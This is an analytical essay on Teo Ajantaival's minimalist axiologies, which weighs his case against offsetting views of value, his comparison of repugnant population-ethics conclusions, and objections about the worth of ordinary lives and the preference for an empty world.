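# Teo Ajantaival's Minimalist Axiologies and Suffering-Focused Ethics

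## What a minimalist view of value is, and why Ajantaival rejects offsetting

According to a minimalist view of value, nothing is good in itself. One outcome is better than another only because it contains, or leads to, less of something bad, such as suffering. The idea has roots in Buddhist and Epicurean philosophy, and earlier writers called such views "purely negative" or "purely suffering-focused". Teo Ajantaival (2024) gave these views their present name and defended them at length in *Minimalist Axiologies: Alternatives to 'Good Minus Bad' Views of Value*. He mainly argues against the assumption that enough happiness or other goods can make up for any suffering.

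Ajantaival studied psychology at the University of Helsinki, with minors that included mathematics, cognitive science and analytic philosophy. In February 2019 he asked on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, "Why do you reject negative utilitarianism?" Negative utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that minimises suffering. He then wrote six essays for the Center for Reducing Suffering, a nonprofit that Magnus Vinding co-founded in 2020. They appeared between May 2021 and November 2023, and he published them as a book in July 2024. Vinding edited the book and contributed a dozen of its paragraphs. Ajantaival no longer seems to work at the center. It still listed him as a researcher in November 2025, but his name is missing from its *Team* page of July 2026, and his forum profile now reads "Worked on suffering-focused ethics". Vinding left in 2026,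 according to the *About* page of his website.

### The basic terms

An axiology is a theory of what makes one outcome better or worse than another, not of what anyone ought to do. Something has independent, or intrinsic, value if it has value apart from its effects. The value something has because of its effects is usually called instrumental value, but Ajantaival prefers "relational value" because "instrumental" makes people think of a mere tool. On a minimalist view, relational value always consists in reducing something bad.

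Suppose a woman plays the piano for an hour after work. On an offsetting (or "good minus bad") view, her enjoyment is good in itself, and enough such hours can make up for a migraine or anything else that goes badly in her life. On a minimalist view, the hour is valuable because it relieves the day's tension, and perhaps because it leaves her more patient with her children.

Philosophers distinguish the two views by comparing cases "all else equal", which means assuming that the lives compared affect no one outside the comparison. Suppose two versions of her evening are equally free of tension, boredom and longing, and have the same consequences for her later life and none for anyone else, but only one includes the music and the enjoyment. The offsetting view ranks the musical evening higher, while the minimalist view ranks the two equally. Ajantaival insists that the assumption that all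 else is equal is almost always false in practice, and he relies heavily on this point when he explains how a life can be worth living.

Let *g* be the total of independent goods in a life and *b* the total of independent bads, neither below zero. The simplest offsetting view sets wellbeing at *W* = *g* − *b*, and the offsetting premise is that for every *b*, some *g* makes *W* positive. The simplest minimalist view drops *g*, so *W* = −*b*. Wellbeing is then at most zero, the level of a completely untroubled life. Critics sometimes call that life merely neutral, or "not particularly happy". Ajantaival objects to this wording because zero on this scale means that nothing is wrong.

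Minimalist views are one kind of suffering-focused ethics, which includes any view that gives special priority to suffering. Many people who hold suffering-focused views think pleasure is good in itself, and may simply give suffering more weight. Vinding makes this point in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* (2020), where he also discusses the philosopher Clark Wolf, who accepts happiness as a good but denies that it can compensate for suffering. Anyone who thinks there are no independent goods must reject offsetting, but it is also possible to reject offsetting while accepting such goods, as Wolf does.

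### What the different versions count as bad

Minimalist views differ on whether anything bad has happened to a contented man who dies painlessly in his sleep with a novel half written.

For Epicureans, the bad thing is disturbance. Epicurus prized tranquillity, which is freedom from physical pain and mental distress, and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve quotes his maxim: "The removal of all pain is the limit of the magnitude of pleasures." Minimalists who draw on Epicurus distinguish kinetic pleasure, the active removal of a pain or lack (drinking when thirsty), from static pleasure, the undisturbed state that follows, and they rank nothing above the static kind. Epicurus may not have been a minimalist, though. According to Voorhoeve, he thought that the best life was the one with the greatest pleasure and that the greatest pleasures arise in tranquillity, which is a more favourable view of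 pleasure than *W* = −*b* suggests.

Lukas Gloor's *Tranquilism* (2017) replaces disturbance with craving. The paper, on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines a craving as "a consciously experienced need to change something about the current experience". On this theory, a pain is not bad in itself if the person feeling it has no craving to end it. It also holds that no experience is better than flow, meditative calm or dreamless sleep, because nobody in these states needs anything to be different. Gloor offers tranquilism only as an account of wellbeing, which could form part of a larger moral theory where other things also matter.

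The sleeping novelist felt no disturbance and no craving, so his death was not bad for him under either theory. Both are experientialist views, on which only conscious experience directly affects how well a life goes.

Christoph Fehige disagrees. He defends antifrustrationism, the view that we should minimise frustrated preferences. On this view, satisfying a preference adds no value beyond avoiding its frustration. Peter Singer once used the image of a ledger, in which creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit and satisfying it only cancels the debit. Fehige holds that people need not be aware of their preferences, so the novelist's wish to finish his book can be frustrated after he has stopped feeling anything. Similarly, on Johann Frick's theory of conditional interests, we have reason to satisfy the interests that people have, but no reason to create new people so that there will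 be more satisfied interests.

A minimalist can also take a conventional list of objective goods, such as autonomy, knowledge and achievement, and count the lack of each as a bad. Full autonomy can then at most bring a person to an untroubled level. The list may also include premature death as a bad in its own right, in which case the novelist's death and his unfinished book are separate bads for him.

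Ajantaival surveys the whole family of minimalist views, but his own is narrower. It is consequentialist (outcomes alone decide whether an act is right), welfarist (wellbeing alone decides how good an outcome is) and experience-focused, and it gives priority to preventing unbearable suffering. For him, the novelist's death matters only through its effects on someone's experience. Few philosophers would go that far. Of the 967 people who answered the question about wellbeing in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of English-speaking philosophers, which he cites, 10% favoured hedonism or experientialism exclusively. He often answers objections by pointing to frustrated preferences or objective bads, which defends minimalism in general but not his own version.

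### The case against offsetting

Everybody accepts that severe bads can outweigh mild ones, as when a nurse treats a burn before a sprained wrist. Ajantaival points out that this compares one bad with another, and doesn't support the different idea that creating something good elsewhere would make up for the burn. He is right, and the distinction is useful because "outweigh" can mean either. Vinding complains in the Center for Reducing Suffering essay that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, the founders of classical utilitarianism, say little to justify the second idea.

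Decision theory does not supply the missing argument that wellbeing must have a plus side and a minus side. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that if someone's preferences between gambles meet four consistency conditions, numbers can represent those preferences, and the person chooses as if maximising the expected total. But the theorem does not fix where zero lies, and someone who ranks outcomes by −*b* can meet all four conditions. Ajantaival suspects that people project the number line onto experience out of habit.

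Ajantaival's premise that nothing ranks above an untroubled state is also substantive, and it needs an argument as much as offsetting does. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Toby Ord counts the lack of support for negative utilitarianism against it, saying that to the best of his knowledge no mainstream philosopher has ever held it. This makes the view sound more isolated than it is, because philosophers have held related views. Fehige proposed antifrustrationism in 1998, and Ajantaival finds a minimalist account of wellbeing in Schopenhauer.

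Ajantaival's most vivid argument concerns a single "rollercoaster life" that contains long stretches of unbearable agony and a great deal of bliss. The bliss is what he calls a non-relieving good, because it relieves nobody's suffering or need. If the agony amounts to *b*, the offsetting premise guarantees that some amount of bliss *g* exceeds it. With that much bliss, *W* is above zero, and the rollercoaster life has more wellbeing than a life with no trouble at all.

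That verdict is hard to accept, but it depends on the word "every" in the premise, which an offsetter can give up. Someone who thinks that bliss makes up for headaches and dull afternoons, but never for unbearable agony, avoids the verdict while keeping pleasure as an independent good. So do Wolf and anyone else who thinks there is a limit to how much good a life can hold. But when the bad is smaller, the formula *W* = −*b* implies that eighty joyful years with one stubbed toe contain less wellbeing than eighty years of dreamless sleep, which many readers will find at least as hard to believe.

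Surveys of ordinary opinion fit the middle position better than either extreme. Vinding (2022), in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, cites a study in which people thought, on average, that a population needs considerably more happiness than suffering to be good overall. He rightly uses this result against the claim that people see the two as symmetrical. But respondents who ask for more happiness evidently believe that enough of it can offset suffering.

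### Does pleasure only feel good by comparison?

Much therefore depends on whether suffering has a positive counterpart. Ajantaival reports that when he and others examine their best experiences, they find no quality that could be the opposite of suffering. He encourages readers to examine their own. Vinding's *A phenomenological argument against a positive counterpart to suffering* (2022) develops the same idea and distinguishes it from the older claim that supposedly neutral moments contain small, hidden discomforts.

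People who try the exercise disagree about what they find. In *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, a dialogue on Brian Tomasik's website Essays on Reducing Suffering, the speaker who defends symmetry argues that pain and pleasure are opposites because pain comes with an urge to make it stop and pleasure with an urge to make it continue. A follower of Gloor could reply that an urgent need for pleasure to continue is itself a craving, and therefore bad.

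*Pleasure and suffering are not conceptual opposites* supports a better reply. On its analysis, suffering probably involves both unpleasantness and desire, which works partly by seizing a person's attention. Pleasure is the opposite of unpleasantness alone, as liking is the opposite of disliking. If that is correct, anyone who searches their experience for a positive opposite of suffering is looking for the wrong thing, and failing to find it is little evidence about whether pleasure is good.

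Ajantaival also argues that so many people believe in positive states because they mistake relief for something more. This explanation clearly has considerable merit. Water, for example, is delicious after a long walk and gets duller with every mouthful. Drawing on a reading of Schopenhauer, he sorts pleasures into those that satisfy a lack and those that distract from one. To show how common lacks are, he reproduces Simon Knutsson's list of what a fully undisturbed person would be free from. It includes boredom, restlessness, envy, tiredness and the feeling of being an impostor, so hardly anyone would count as undisturbed for long while awake.

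Pleasures that follow no detectable craving are awkward for the minimalist. A man walking home, thinking about nothing in particular, catches the scent of a lime tree in flower. He was not longing for it, but he likes it, and he does not mind when it fades. Liking seems to occur here without wanting. This is the strongest ground for calling pleasure good in itself, because the man's state appears to have improved without anything having needed relief. The minimalist can say that he must have been slightly bored or tense beforehand, and perhaps he was. But if every pleasure counts as proof of an earlier disturbance, then no experience could count against the theory, and the argument no longer relies on introspection.

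Gloor's theory works better for the lime tree example because it does not depend on hidden discomfort. He can grant that the scent is pleasant but deny that the walk would have been worse without it, since the man would not have missed it. Ajantaival describes this as respecting a person's "inside view", against the "outside view" that more pleasure would always be better for someone who has no desire for it. The position is coherent and seems the best available to an experientialist minimalist. But it is no longer a discovery about what experience is like, because both sides can agree on everything the man feels and still disagree about whether the pleasant walk is better than an equally untroubled one without the pleasure.

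Reports from meditators have the same problem. *Notes on equanimity from the inside* checks tranquilism against experience on retreat and finds that it gets a lot right. But it also reports that, during equanimity, certain questions about how to act well "stopped quite working". Someone in that state can credibly report that nothing feels missing, but it is less clear that they can compare the state with joy.

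Parsimony is not enough to decide between minimalism and offsetting. Ajantaival argues that a theory with suffering alone is simpler than one with suffering and a positive counterpart, and he explains in *New Book*, his announcement of the 2024 volume, that "minimalist" can refer to how few fundamental assumptions a theory needs. But simplicity is a reason to choose between theories that account for the same facts, and the offsetter thinks the goodness of pleasure is one of those facts. A theory on which pleasure alone has independent value and suffering is just its absence would be equally simple. Hardly anyone would accept it, because agony is so obviously more than a shortage of pleasure, and that is a judgement about experience that does not depend on parsimony. Versions of minimalism with several independent bads also lose some of the advantage in simplicity, and Ajantaival says he toned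 down the book's emphasis on a single value partly to accommodate them.

More recently, nathanhb (2026) objected in *Against Suffering-Minimization* that suffering signals that something of value is at stake, and that the capacity to suffer is inseparable from the capacity for the things people care about. Grief, for example, hurts because the dead person mattered. If all suffering were like grief, it would make little sense to count the suffering and ignore the value it signals. But a severe headache may signal no loss and still be terrible, so at least some suffering is bad whether or not it signals anything valuable. A minimalist can say that even grief signals a frustrated preference or an unmet need. The offsetter will answer that people have such preferences because some things are worth wanting, so the two sides still disagree about whether anything is good in itself.

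Besides appealing to introspection and simplicity, Ajantaival argues that offsetting views have implications about whole populations that are harder to accept. One is the Very Repugnant Conclusion, that a world with many terrible lives and enough barely good ones is better than a world of excellent lives.

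## Comparing the worst implications of rival views about populations

The Very Repugnant Conclusion (VRC) is a harsher version of the Repugnant Conclusion, which Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit's conclusion is that, compared with ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives that are barely worth living. Parfit found this "very hard to accept", and Venkatesh notes in *Repugnance and Perfection* that most people share his reaction.

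The conclusion is hard to avoid because each step towards it looks harmless. The first step adds ten billion people at a wellbeing of +40 to the ten billion at +100. The new people have lives worth living and take nothing from anyone, so adding them doesn't seem to make the world worse. The second step puts everyone at +75, which raises both the total and the average. Anyone who keeps repeating these two steps ends up with a vast population whose wellbeing is just above zero, and seems committed to calling it better than the original one.

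Minimalists reject the first step. In *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, Ajantaival (2021) assumes that people at +40 have some troubles, so adding them creates new problems. Parfit originally pictured lives barely worth living as ones that "never suffer". If the added people never suffer, a minimalist has no objection to them, but also no reason to create them for their own sake.

### Adding terrible lives

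Gustaf Arrhenius introduced the Very Repugnant Conclusion (VRC) in 2003. Suppose that World 1 contains 10 billion lives at wellbeing +100, a total of 1 trillion. World 2 contains 20 billion lives at −100, full of pain, and 3.1 trillion lives at +1. Its total is −2 trillion plus 3.1 trillion, or 1.1 trillion, so a view that ranks worlds by total wellbeing prefers World 2. Even if the terrible lives were worse or more numerous, enough extra lives at +1 would always give World 2 the higher total.

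A minimalist counts only what is bad. If the excellent lives contain no suffering, World 1 scores zero and World 2 scores −2 trillion at best, so World 1 is better. Ajantaival concludes that this holds on every minimalist view.

This assumes that the excellent lives contain little suffering. A life could also reach +100 with 400 units of good and 300 of bad, and then World 1 would contain 3 trillion units of suffering. If the terrible lives contained 100 units of suffering each and the barely good lives none, a minimalist would have to prefer World 2. Minimalists still avoid the VRC, because it is a claim about any excellent lives, including untroubled ones. But most people would choose World 1 partly because its inhabitants are flourishing, and minimalists don't choose it for that reason.

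### The argument that no view escapes

In a 2018 working paper, Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears made three claims about welfarist views:

1. No leading view avoids the VRC.
2. No other view in the literature avoids a close relative, the Extended Very Repugnant Conclusion (XVRC).
3. The XVRC is just as repugnant as the VRC.

Spears and Budolfson (2021) published a later version of the argument, with formal proofs, as *Repugnant conclusions*. They allow for a background population that the choice does not affect, such as everyone who has already died. With such a population, even average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average wellbeing and had a reputation for escaping Parfit's conclusion, implies a repugnant conclusion. Suppose that ten people at −10 exist whatever happens, and the choice is between adding ten people at +9 and adding 10,000 people at one millionth of a unit above zero.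 Adding the ten happy people brings the average to −0.5. Adding the 10,000 brings it to about −0.01, because the misery is averaged over many more people, so average utilitarianism ranks this option higher, while total utilitarianism ranks adding the happy ten higher.

The XVRC also allows tiny benefits to people who already exist. Let ε be any positive amount of wellbeing, however small. An ε-change either raises one person's wellbeing by ε or adds one new life at level ε, and nobody may receive more than one. According to the XVRC, for any number of excellent lives, any number of terrible lives and any ε, there is some base population (possibly empty) and some number of ε-changes such that adding the terrible lives and making the ε-changes is better than adding the excellent lives.

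Even maximin, which ranks worlds by how well off the worst-off person is, implies the XVRC. If someone in the base population is even worse off than the people with the new terrible lives, maximin gives a tiny benefit to that person priority over everything else.

Spears and Budolfson infer that these conclusions cannot help anyone choose between theories, and may not be so repugnant. They quote a statement by 29 economists and philosophers, themselves included, that a theory need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion to be adequate. Spears and Budolfson's later chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* also offers "deflationary responses" to the Repugnant Conclusion.

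If every view about populations has unpleasant implications, then having them cannot be enough to disqualify a view. But some of these implications may be worse than others, so Ajantaival looks for the least unpleasant.

### Ajantaival's minimalist versions

Ajantaival (2022), in *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant*, takes the three claims in order. The first concerns only "leading" views. Minimalist views are not among these, and they avoid the VRC. The second does not strictly apply to minimalist views either, because the XVRC compares the terrible lives with lives of positive wellbeing, and minimalists think no life has positive wellbeing. To his credit, Ajantaival extends the definition of the XVRC so that slight relief from suffering counts as an ε-change, and then works out what minimalists would have to accept.

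The answer depends on how minimalist views add up bads. On Archimedean views, enough of a small good or bad always outweighs a large one. Suppose that adding 1,000 lives at −1,000 each would reduce the suffering of 2 million other people by one unit each. The new lives add 1 million units of suffering and the relief removes 2 million, so an Archimedean minimalist must call this an improvement.

The same arithmetic leads to the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, in which a large enough number of barely bad lives is worse than a population of terrible ones. Two million lives at −1 total −2 million, while 1,000 lives at −1,000 total −1 million. An Archimedean minimalist would therefore choose a thousand people in torment over two million who are slightly uncomfortable.

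Lexical views block such trades by holding that some bads outrank any amount of milder ones. According to Baker's *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, these views are popular partly because they can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and its negative counterpart. The simplest version has a sharp threshold at which suffering becomes unbearable. A minimalist who accepts such a threshold must accept adding any number of barely bearable states of suffering if this prevents a single unbearable one.

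Other lexical views replace the breaking point with a range. On these views, wholly unbearable suffering is worse than any amount of wholly bearable suffering, and cases in between are less clear-cut. A minimalist who holds such a view can accept adding any amount of wholly bearable suffering to reduce the number of wholly unbearable states. This implication is much easier to accept, and many people unfamiliar with axiology would probably agree that no number of mild headaches is as bad as torture.

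Ajantaival constructs a lexical offsetting view for comparison. It has one threshold between lower and higher pleasures and another between bearable and unbearable suffering. Lower pleasures can never make up for unbearable suffering, but enough higher pleasures can. On this view, it may be right to add lives of unbearable suffering so that enough other people can each have one more higher pleasure.

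### Three sources of repugnance

Ajantaival identifies three features that make such conclusions repugnant.

One of the worst implications of offsetting views is that it can be right to make some people suffer unbearably so that others can have goods they do not need. The clearest example is "Creating hell to please the blissful", which Vinding devised in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions*. Imagine a utopia of 10 billion people who have 100 units of pleasure at every moment of their lives except one, when they have 99. None of them is suffering, and they would barely notice the missing unit. Filling the gap for everyone would add 10 billion units. A hellish life at −1 million subtracts 1 million, so 5,000 such lives would subtract only 5 billion, and an Archimedean offsetter should be willing to create them to fill the gap.

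Vinding rejects Archimedean minimalism because he finds it "unacceptably implausible" that a small hell could be better than a vast number of mild sufferings. But he is surely right that the hell in his own example is even harder to justify, since it relieves nobody.

The "rollercoaster" life is another source. The description of World 2 allows each of the 3.1 trillion lives at +1 to contain 10,000 units of agony and 10,001 units of bliss. That would add 31 quadrillion units of agony to the world, more than 15,000 times what the terrible lives contain, but a total view would still rank the world the same. Ajantaival also describes lives in which a huge number of slightly pleasant moments makes up for the agony, so that each life is a small VRC. Minimalists don't allow pleasure to cancel agony, so they face neither version.

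The third is that trivial changes for many people can justify unbearable suffering for a few. Budolfson and Spears seem to think most of the repugnance comes from this implication, which Archimedean minimalists face as much as anyone.

Ajantaival then lists, for each way of adding up value, which conclusions an offsetting view and a minimalist view have to accept:

| How value adds up | Conclusions listed | Offsetting view accepts | Minimalist view accepts |
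|---|---|---|---|
| Archimedean | 15 | 15 | 2 |
| Lexical, sharp threshold | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Lexical, no sharp threshold | 4 | 4 | 1 |

In each case, the offsetting view also implies the minimalist's conclusions, because an offsetter cares about relieving suffering too and will make the same trades as the minimalist, along with others. Ajantaival therefore rejects the third claim and says the comparison strongly favours minimalism, whichever theory of aggregation is correct.

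### Is it bad not to create happy lives?

Choosing World 2 also means giving up ten billion excellent lives, which many people would see as part of what is wrong with that choice. Ajantaival does not count this loss as a source of repugnance. The omission helps the minimalist view far more than the offsetting view, though it might look like a concession to the offsetting view because that view chooses World 2.

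The earlier example of 1,000 lives at −1,000 shows why. Ajantaival's minimalist version of the XVRC compares adding these lives with doing nothing, whereas Budolfson and Spears compare adding terrible lives with adding excellent ones. Suppose we restore the option of adding excellent lives. If creating the terrible lives comes with one unit of relief for each of 1,000,001 people, the minimalist's total improves by one unit. Creating excellent, untroubled lives doesn't change the total, whether there are ten billion of them or ten trillion. So the minimalist would rather create the thousand terrible lives. On a total view, it would take more than a trillion one-unit benefits to justify giving up ten billion lives at +100. Anyone who thinks it matters whether excellent lives exist will find that the minimalist gives them up for far too small a benefit.

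Ajantaival gives several reasons for thinking that whether happy lives exist does not matter, all else equal. Phrases like "full of love and accomplishment" make us think of good friends, parents and colleagues, who improve other people's lives. To remove this influence, he asks us to imagine happy lives that never affect anyone outside them, such as lives in a sealed simulation or on a closed island. He also asks us to suppose that nobody will ever learn what we chose and that we will forget it ourselves. He again appeals to introspection and to Singer's ledger of preferences.

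The appeals to introspection and the ledger can add little here, because they are arguments for minimalism itself, and somebody who accepted them would not need the tables. The isolation test is better because it doesn't presuppose minimalism. It also favours Ajantaival, since torture in a sealed simulation still seems terrible, while bliss in one may seem rather pointless.

Still, the result may depend on how we picture the isolation, because a person alone in a simulation has no real friends, and many people think friendship is part of a good life. A better test is a distant planet that no outsider will ever hear of, where ten billion people fall in love, tell jokes, raise children and die old after very little pain. I suspect nobody's intuition about such a planet is perfectly reliable, but plenty of people would think it makes the universe better.

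Minimalists can answer that the love and the jokes only meet needs that the inhabitants have because they exist. But this restates minimalism, and it will not persuade anyone who still values the planet after considering it in isolation, as Ajantaival asks.

### What the tables leave out

The count of 15 to 2 exaggerates the difference. Ajantaival lists five Archimedean conclusions in three versions each: a plain one, one with rollercoaster lives, and one with lives that are small VRCs of their own. The ten extra entries all arise because offsetting views let pleasure cancel agony within a life, and without them the count is 5 to 2.

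The lists also omit the conclusions that only a minimalist has to accept. Suppose we could add a trillion joyful lives, each with one mildly unpleasant evening and no effect on anyone else. Every suffering-focused minimalist, Archimedean or lexical, must say that this would make the world worse, while most offsetters would say that it would make the world much better. If the lists included this case, the minimalist's conclusions would no longer be a subset of the offsetter's. The lists should also include the preference for an empty world, which the next section discusses.

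Ajantaival also omits the rival that does best by his own standards. On this middle view, pleasure can make up for bearable suffering but never for unbearable agony. Someone who holds it rejects the rollercoaster lives and refuses to create agony for the sake of higher pleasures. In the table for sharp thresholds, they would accept one of the four conclusions, like the minimalist. They would also prefer World 1 to World 2 if the terrible lives in World 2 are unbearable, and they could still welcome the happy planet.

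Ajantaival could correctly say that this middle view is no longer an offsetting view in his sense. But then the tables mainly count against offsetting agony, and give much less reason to deny that there are independent goods. Minimalism keeps some advantage, because the middle view still implies that enough small pleasures can make up for many lifetimes of bearable misery.

People also disagree about what makes the VRC repugnant. If the barely good lives in World 2 were replaced with excellent ones, a million for every terrible life, many offsetters would find the world much easier to accept. This suggests that they were objecting to the triviality of the benefits, not to offsetting itself. For a minimalist, the change makes no difference because the terrible lives are just as terrible. Both reactions are common enough that the VRC cannot serve as neutral evidence against offsetting.

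### Thresholds and small steps

Ajantaival's strongest cases rely on lexical views, so it matters whether those views are defensible. A lexical view with a sharp threshold has an obvious drawback. If pain becomes unbearable at 90 on a scale of 100, then sparing one person a pain of 90 justifies inflicting a pain of 89 on a trillion others. Ajantaival omits this conclusion when he names minimalist conclusions that are less repugnant than the VRC, listing only the Archimedean one and the one without a sharp threshold.

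The lexical view still faces a problem if pain becomes unbearable over a range, for example if it is wholly bearable up to 70 and wholly unbearable from 90. Suppose we replace one person at 90 with a thousand people at 89, and then those thousand with a million at 88. Each change seems to be for the worse, because the pain is almost as bad and a thousand times as many people feel it. After twenty such steps, there are 10⁶⁰ people at 70. If every step is for the worse, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, then all this wholly bearable pain is worse than one person's wholly unbearable pain, which the lexical view denies.

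So its defender has to reject at least one step, even if the multiplier is larger than a thousand. Somewhere between 90 and 70 there must be two neighbouring levels such that some number of people at the higher level is at least as bad as any number at the lower. Ajantaival suggests that comparisons within the range could be Archimedean, but this only moves the break between levels to one of the range's edges. The break would be less sharp, but would remain, if it took a million people at the higher level, rather than one, to be at least as bad as any number at the lower.

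Removing it altogether requires giving up one of the argument's assumptions. Ajantaival cites work by Simon Knutsson that applies many-valued logic to such sequences, so that "this step is for the worse" need not be simply true or false. Parfit tried something similar for the Repugnant Conclusion. He proposed that populations whose lives differ in quality are often only imprecisely comparable, which would interrupt the sequence without denying that betterness is transitive. James Fanciullo argues that this solution still implies two objectionable variants of the conclusion Parfit wanted to avoid. These difficulties are no worse for minimalists than for offsetters who use thresholds, but minimalists need a solution more, because without lexical priority their view still has the implication about the thousand people in torment.

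Risk also brings back the problem of trivial changes. Ajantaival says lexical minimalism is arguably "uniquely resistant" to this problem, on the grounds that extreme suffering is never trivial. But a tiny change in its probability can be trivial, and he acknowledges in a note that lexical versions of the XVRC can be built from such probabilities. If any reduction in the risk of unbearable suffering takes priority, a trillion people should endure bearable pain all their lives to spare one stranger a one-in-a-trillion chance of a minute's agony.

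Ajantaival answers that in practice we should look at the expected amount of unbearable suffering, since we are uncertain where it will occur. A trillion people in constant pain would almost certainly include many whose pain became unbearable, so no sensible lexical minimalist would make this trade in real life. This is convincing as practical guidance, but the tables compare cases with all else equal. In those cases the trillion people's pain is assumed to stay bearable, and the lexical minimalist still has to accept the trade.

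## Whether the view condemns ordinary lives or favours an empty world

Jesper Ryberg and Gustaf Arrhenius objected to Fehige's antifrustrationism that if wellbeing can never rise above zero, it is hard to see how any life could be worth living. On Fehige's view, one year of complete satisfaction contains as much wellbeing as a hundred such years, because both score zero. It also contains more wellbeing than a hundred years with a single frustrated preference, so a baby who died content on her first birthday had a better life than a woman who lived to a hundred and got everything she wanted except an answer to one letter.

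Ajantaival answers by distinguishing a life's contents from its roles. The contents are the person's own experiences, which on his view can be no better than untroubled. The roles are the life's effects on others, and these can be strongly positive because one person can prevent far more suffering than she ever feels. If the woman spent forty years as a nurse, her hundred-year life may have been worth far more than the baby's perfect year. Ajantaival thinks critics miss this because they compare lives with all else equal, which excludes their effects on others.

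Ajantaival applies his isolation test here too, using a sealed black box. For a minimalist, the box cannot have positive value, whatever is inside. He suggests that if our own lives were isolated like this, it would not be absurd to prefer the perfect year to the imperfect century, or even to prefer never existing, since "others would live as if we never had".

But Ryberg and Arrhenius were asking how good the century was for the woman herself, and her usefulness to patients doesn't answer that. Parents who hope their daughter will have a good life don't mainly hope that she will be useful. Judging lives by their roles is also harsh on people who have little effect on others. Suppose a hermit spends fifty years on an island, contented apart from the odd toothache. An offsetter can say that his life was well worth living, but an experientialist minimalist has to say that it would have been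 better, all else equal, if he had never been born.

Another limit of relational value is that it can explain why many individual lives are worth living, but gives no reason to want there to be any lives in the first place. Suppose only two people exist, and each suffers 10 units but would suffer 40 without the other's help. If either had never existed, total suffering would have been 40 instead of 20, so each life improves the world by 20 units. But if neither had existed, there would have been no suffering at all. The same is true of all sentient beings together, because there is nobody outside the group for them to help. Ajantaival acknowledges that the set of all lives has no effects beyond itself.

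### Health, friendship and a night at the theatre

Most people value friendship and joy partly for their own sake, so a minimalist needs to explain why they are valuable. Ajantaival (2021) does this for a range of goods in *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics*. Enjoyment and good health protect people from burnout, which can take years to recover from. Friendship prevents loneliness, and people with strong unmet needs find it harder to care about the needs of others. Autonomy matters because people suffer without it, usually manage their own affairs better than anyone else could, and can speak up against abuses when they are free. Even play and novels teach skills that may later help someone.

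Ajantaival recommends treating such things as good in themselves in everyday life, and working out their relational value only when they conflict. He also makes the fair point that their indirect effects are easy to underestimate. If someone recovers from depression and then works as a nurse for thirty years, her recovery probably does more good by helping her patients than by improving her own mood.

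It is less clear that people value these things for the relief they bring. People sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time, or work hard to buy nicer food, accepting a little suffering for the sake of happiness. Ord argues that a theory that counts such trades as losses works against everyone's interests, and he calls this the main argument against negative utilitarianism. Vinding replies in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022) that these trades often reduce suffering overall. He says running for the bus prevents the embarrassment and regret of arriving late, and going to the theatre prevents boredom, the fear of missing out and the risk of looking like a philistine.

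*Toby Ord's Main Argument Against Negative Utilitarianism Is Correct*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, uses this reply against Vinding. In its example, you hear about a play that a friend would love. She is having a pleasant evening at home, would have to run to get there, and will never learn about the play unless you tell her. If only relief counts, you should not tell her. By the same reasoning, a person who worries that others look down on her taste in wine has more reason to go on a wine-tasting tour than a person who loves wine but wouldn't miss it.

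The best answer, from a reader's comment below the post, is that the friend presumably already wants to see good plays, so keeping quiet would frustrate one of her preferences. This works for Fehige's version of minimalism but not for Ajantaival's, because the friend will never feel the frustration. Ajantaival could say that an evening at the theatre might make her more resilient or bring the two of you closer. Perhaps it would, but few people would tell her for those reasons.

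Hedonists who accept offsetting have a milder version of the same problem. They too must say that friendship and knowledge are valuable only because of their effects on how people feel, though many people value them for their own sake. An offsetting hedonist therefore can't reject minimalism just because it explains away something people care about. But the hedonist can still say that your friend should see the play because she would enjoy it.

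### Would an empty world be perfect?

Ajantaival concedes that, on the experientialist and consequentialist versions of minimalism, no world could be better than one without sentient beings. But a world of completely untroubled lives would be equally good, and far more people share that ideal, so he thinks it is misleading and divisive to present an empty world as what minimalists want.

He also accepts that these versions favour cessation, the instant and painless end of a hypothetical world, even when the world is nearly perfect. If a world contained any number of blissful and meaningful lives, and one of them would include a single moment of slight discomfort, these versions imply that, all else equal, it would be better for the world to end before that moment. Ord describes a similar case, in which someone in a utopia pricks a thumb on a rose thorn and finds that the scent of the rose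 more than makes up for it. A strict negative utilitarian would sacrifice everything good about the utopia to prevent the prick. Ord objects that this would leave everyone worse off, including the person who would have been pricked.

Ajantaival suspects that our reluctance to end such a world is partly a bias towards leaving things as they are. He corrects for this with the reversal test, which Ord himself proposed with Nick Bostrom in 2006. If someone opposes giving pain relief to patients who lack it, we can ask whether they would take it away from patients who already have it. If they wouldn't, they may just be attached to the status quo. Choosing whether to let a world continue or end it has the same two possible outcomes as choosing whether to create its future where there would otherwise be nothing. So the question is whether we would create the near-perfect world.

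The test is useful because "ending the world" sounds violent in a way that "not creating it" doesn't. But plenty of people would gladly create a near-perfect world, so the test gives them no reason to change their minds. It also assumes that it doesn't matter whether the inhabitants already exist and have plans. A consequentialist who cares only about experience has to accept this, but most people don't.

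The test has more force when it concerns a world like ours. David Pearce, who advocates abolishing all suffering, asks whether his critics would press a button that created an exact copy of our world, with all its agony. Someone who would never end the world might still hesitate to create another one. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) cites two experts who rated the lives of farm animals in the United States on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens −8 and −7. Even an offsetter could doubt that a copy containing such lives would be worth making.

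Ajantaival also suggests that the thought of everything ending may distress us more than the slight pain would distress anyone in the near-perfect world, or that we may worry about seeming hostile to life. Either could influence our judgement. But people who value the inhabitants' joy have a simpler explanation for their reluctance, and he can't dismiss it without assuming that joy has no independent value.

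His best defence is that offsetting views have worse implications, and his main example is "Intense Bliss with Hellish Cessation". One world contains people who live forever in complete peace and contentment but never feel the intense pleasures that offsetters count as positive. The other contains intense bliss and then ends in hell. On any offsetting view, even one that gives extra weight to suffering, the second world is better if it contains enough bliss.

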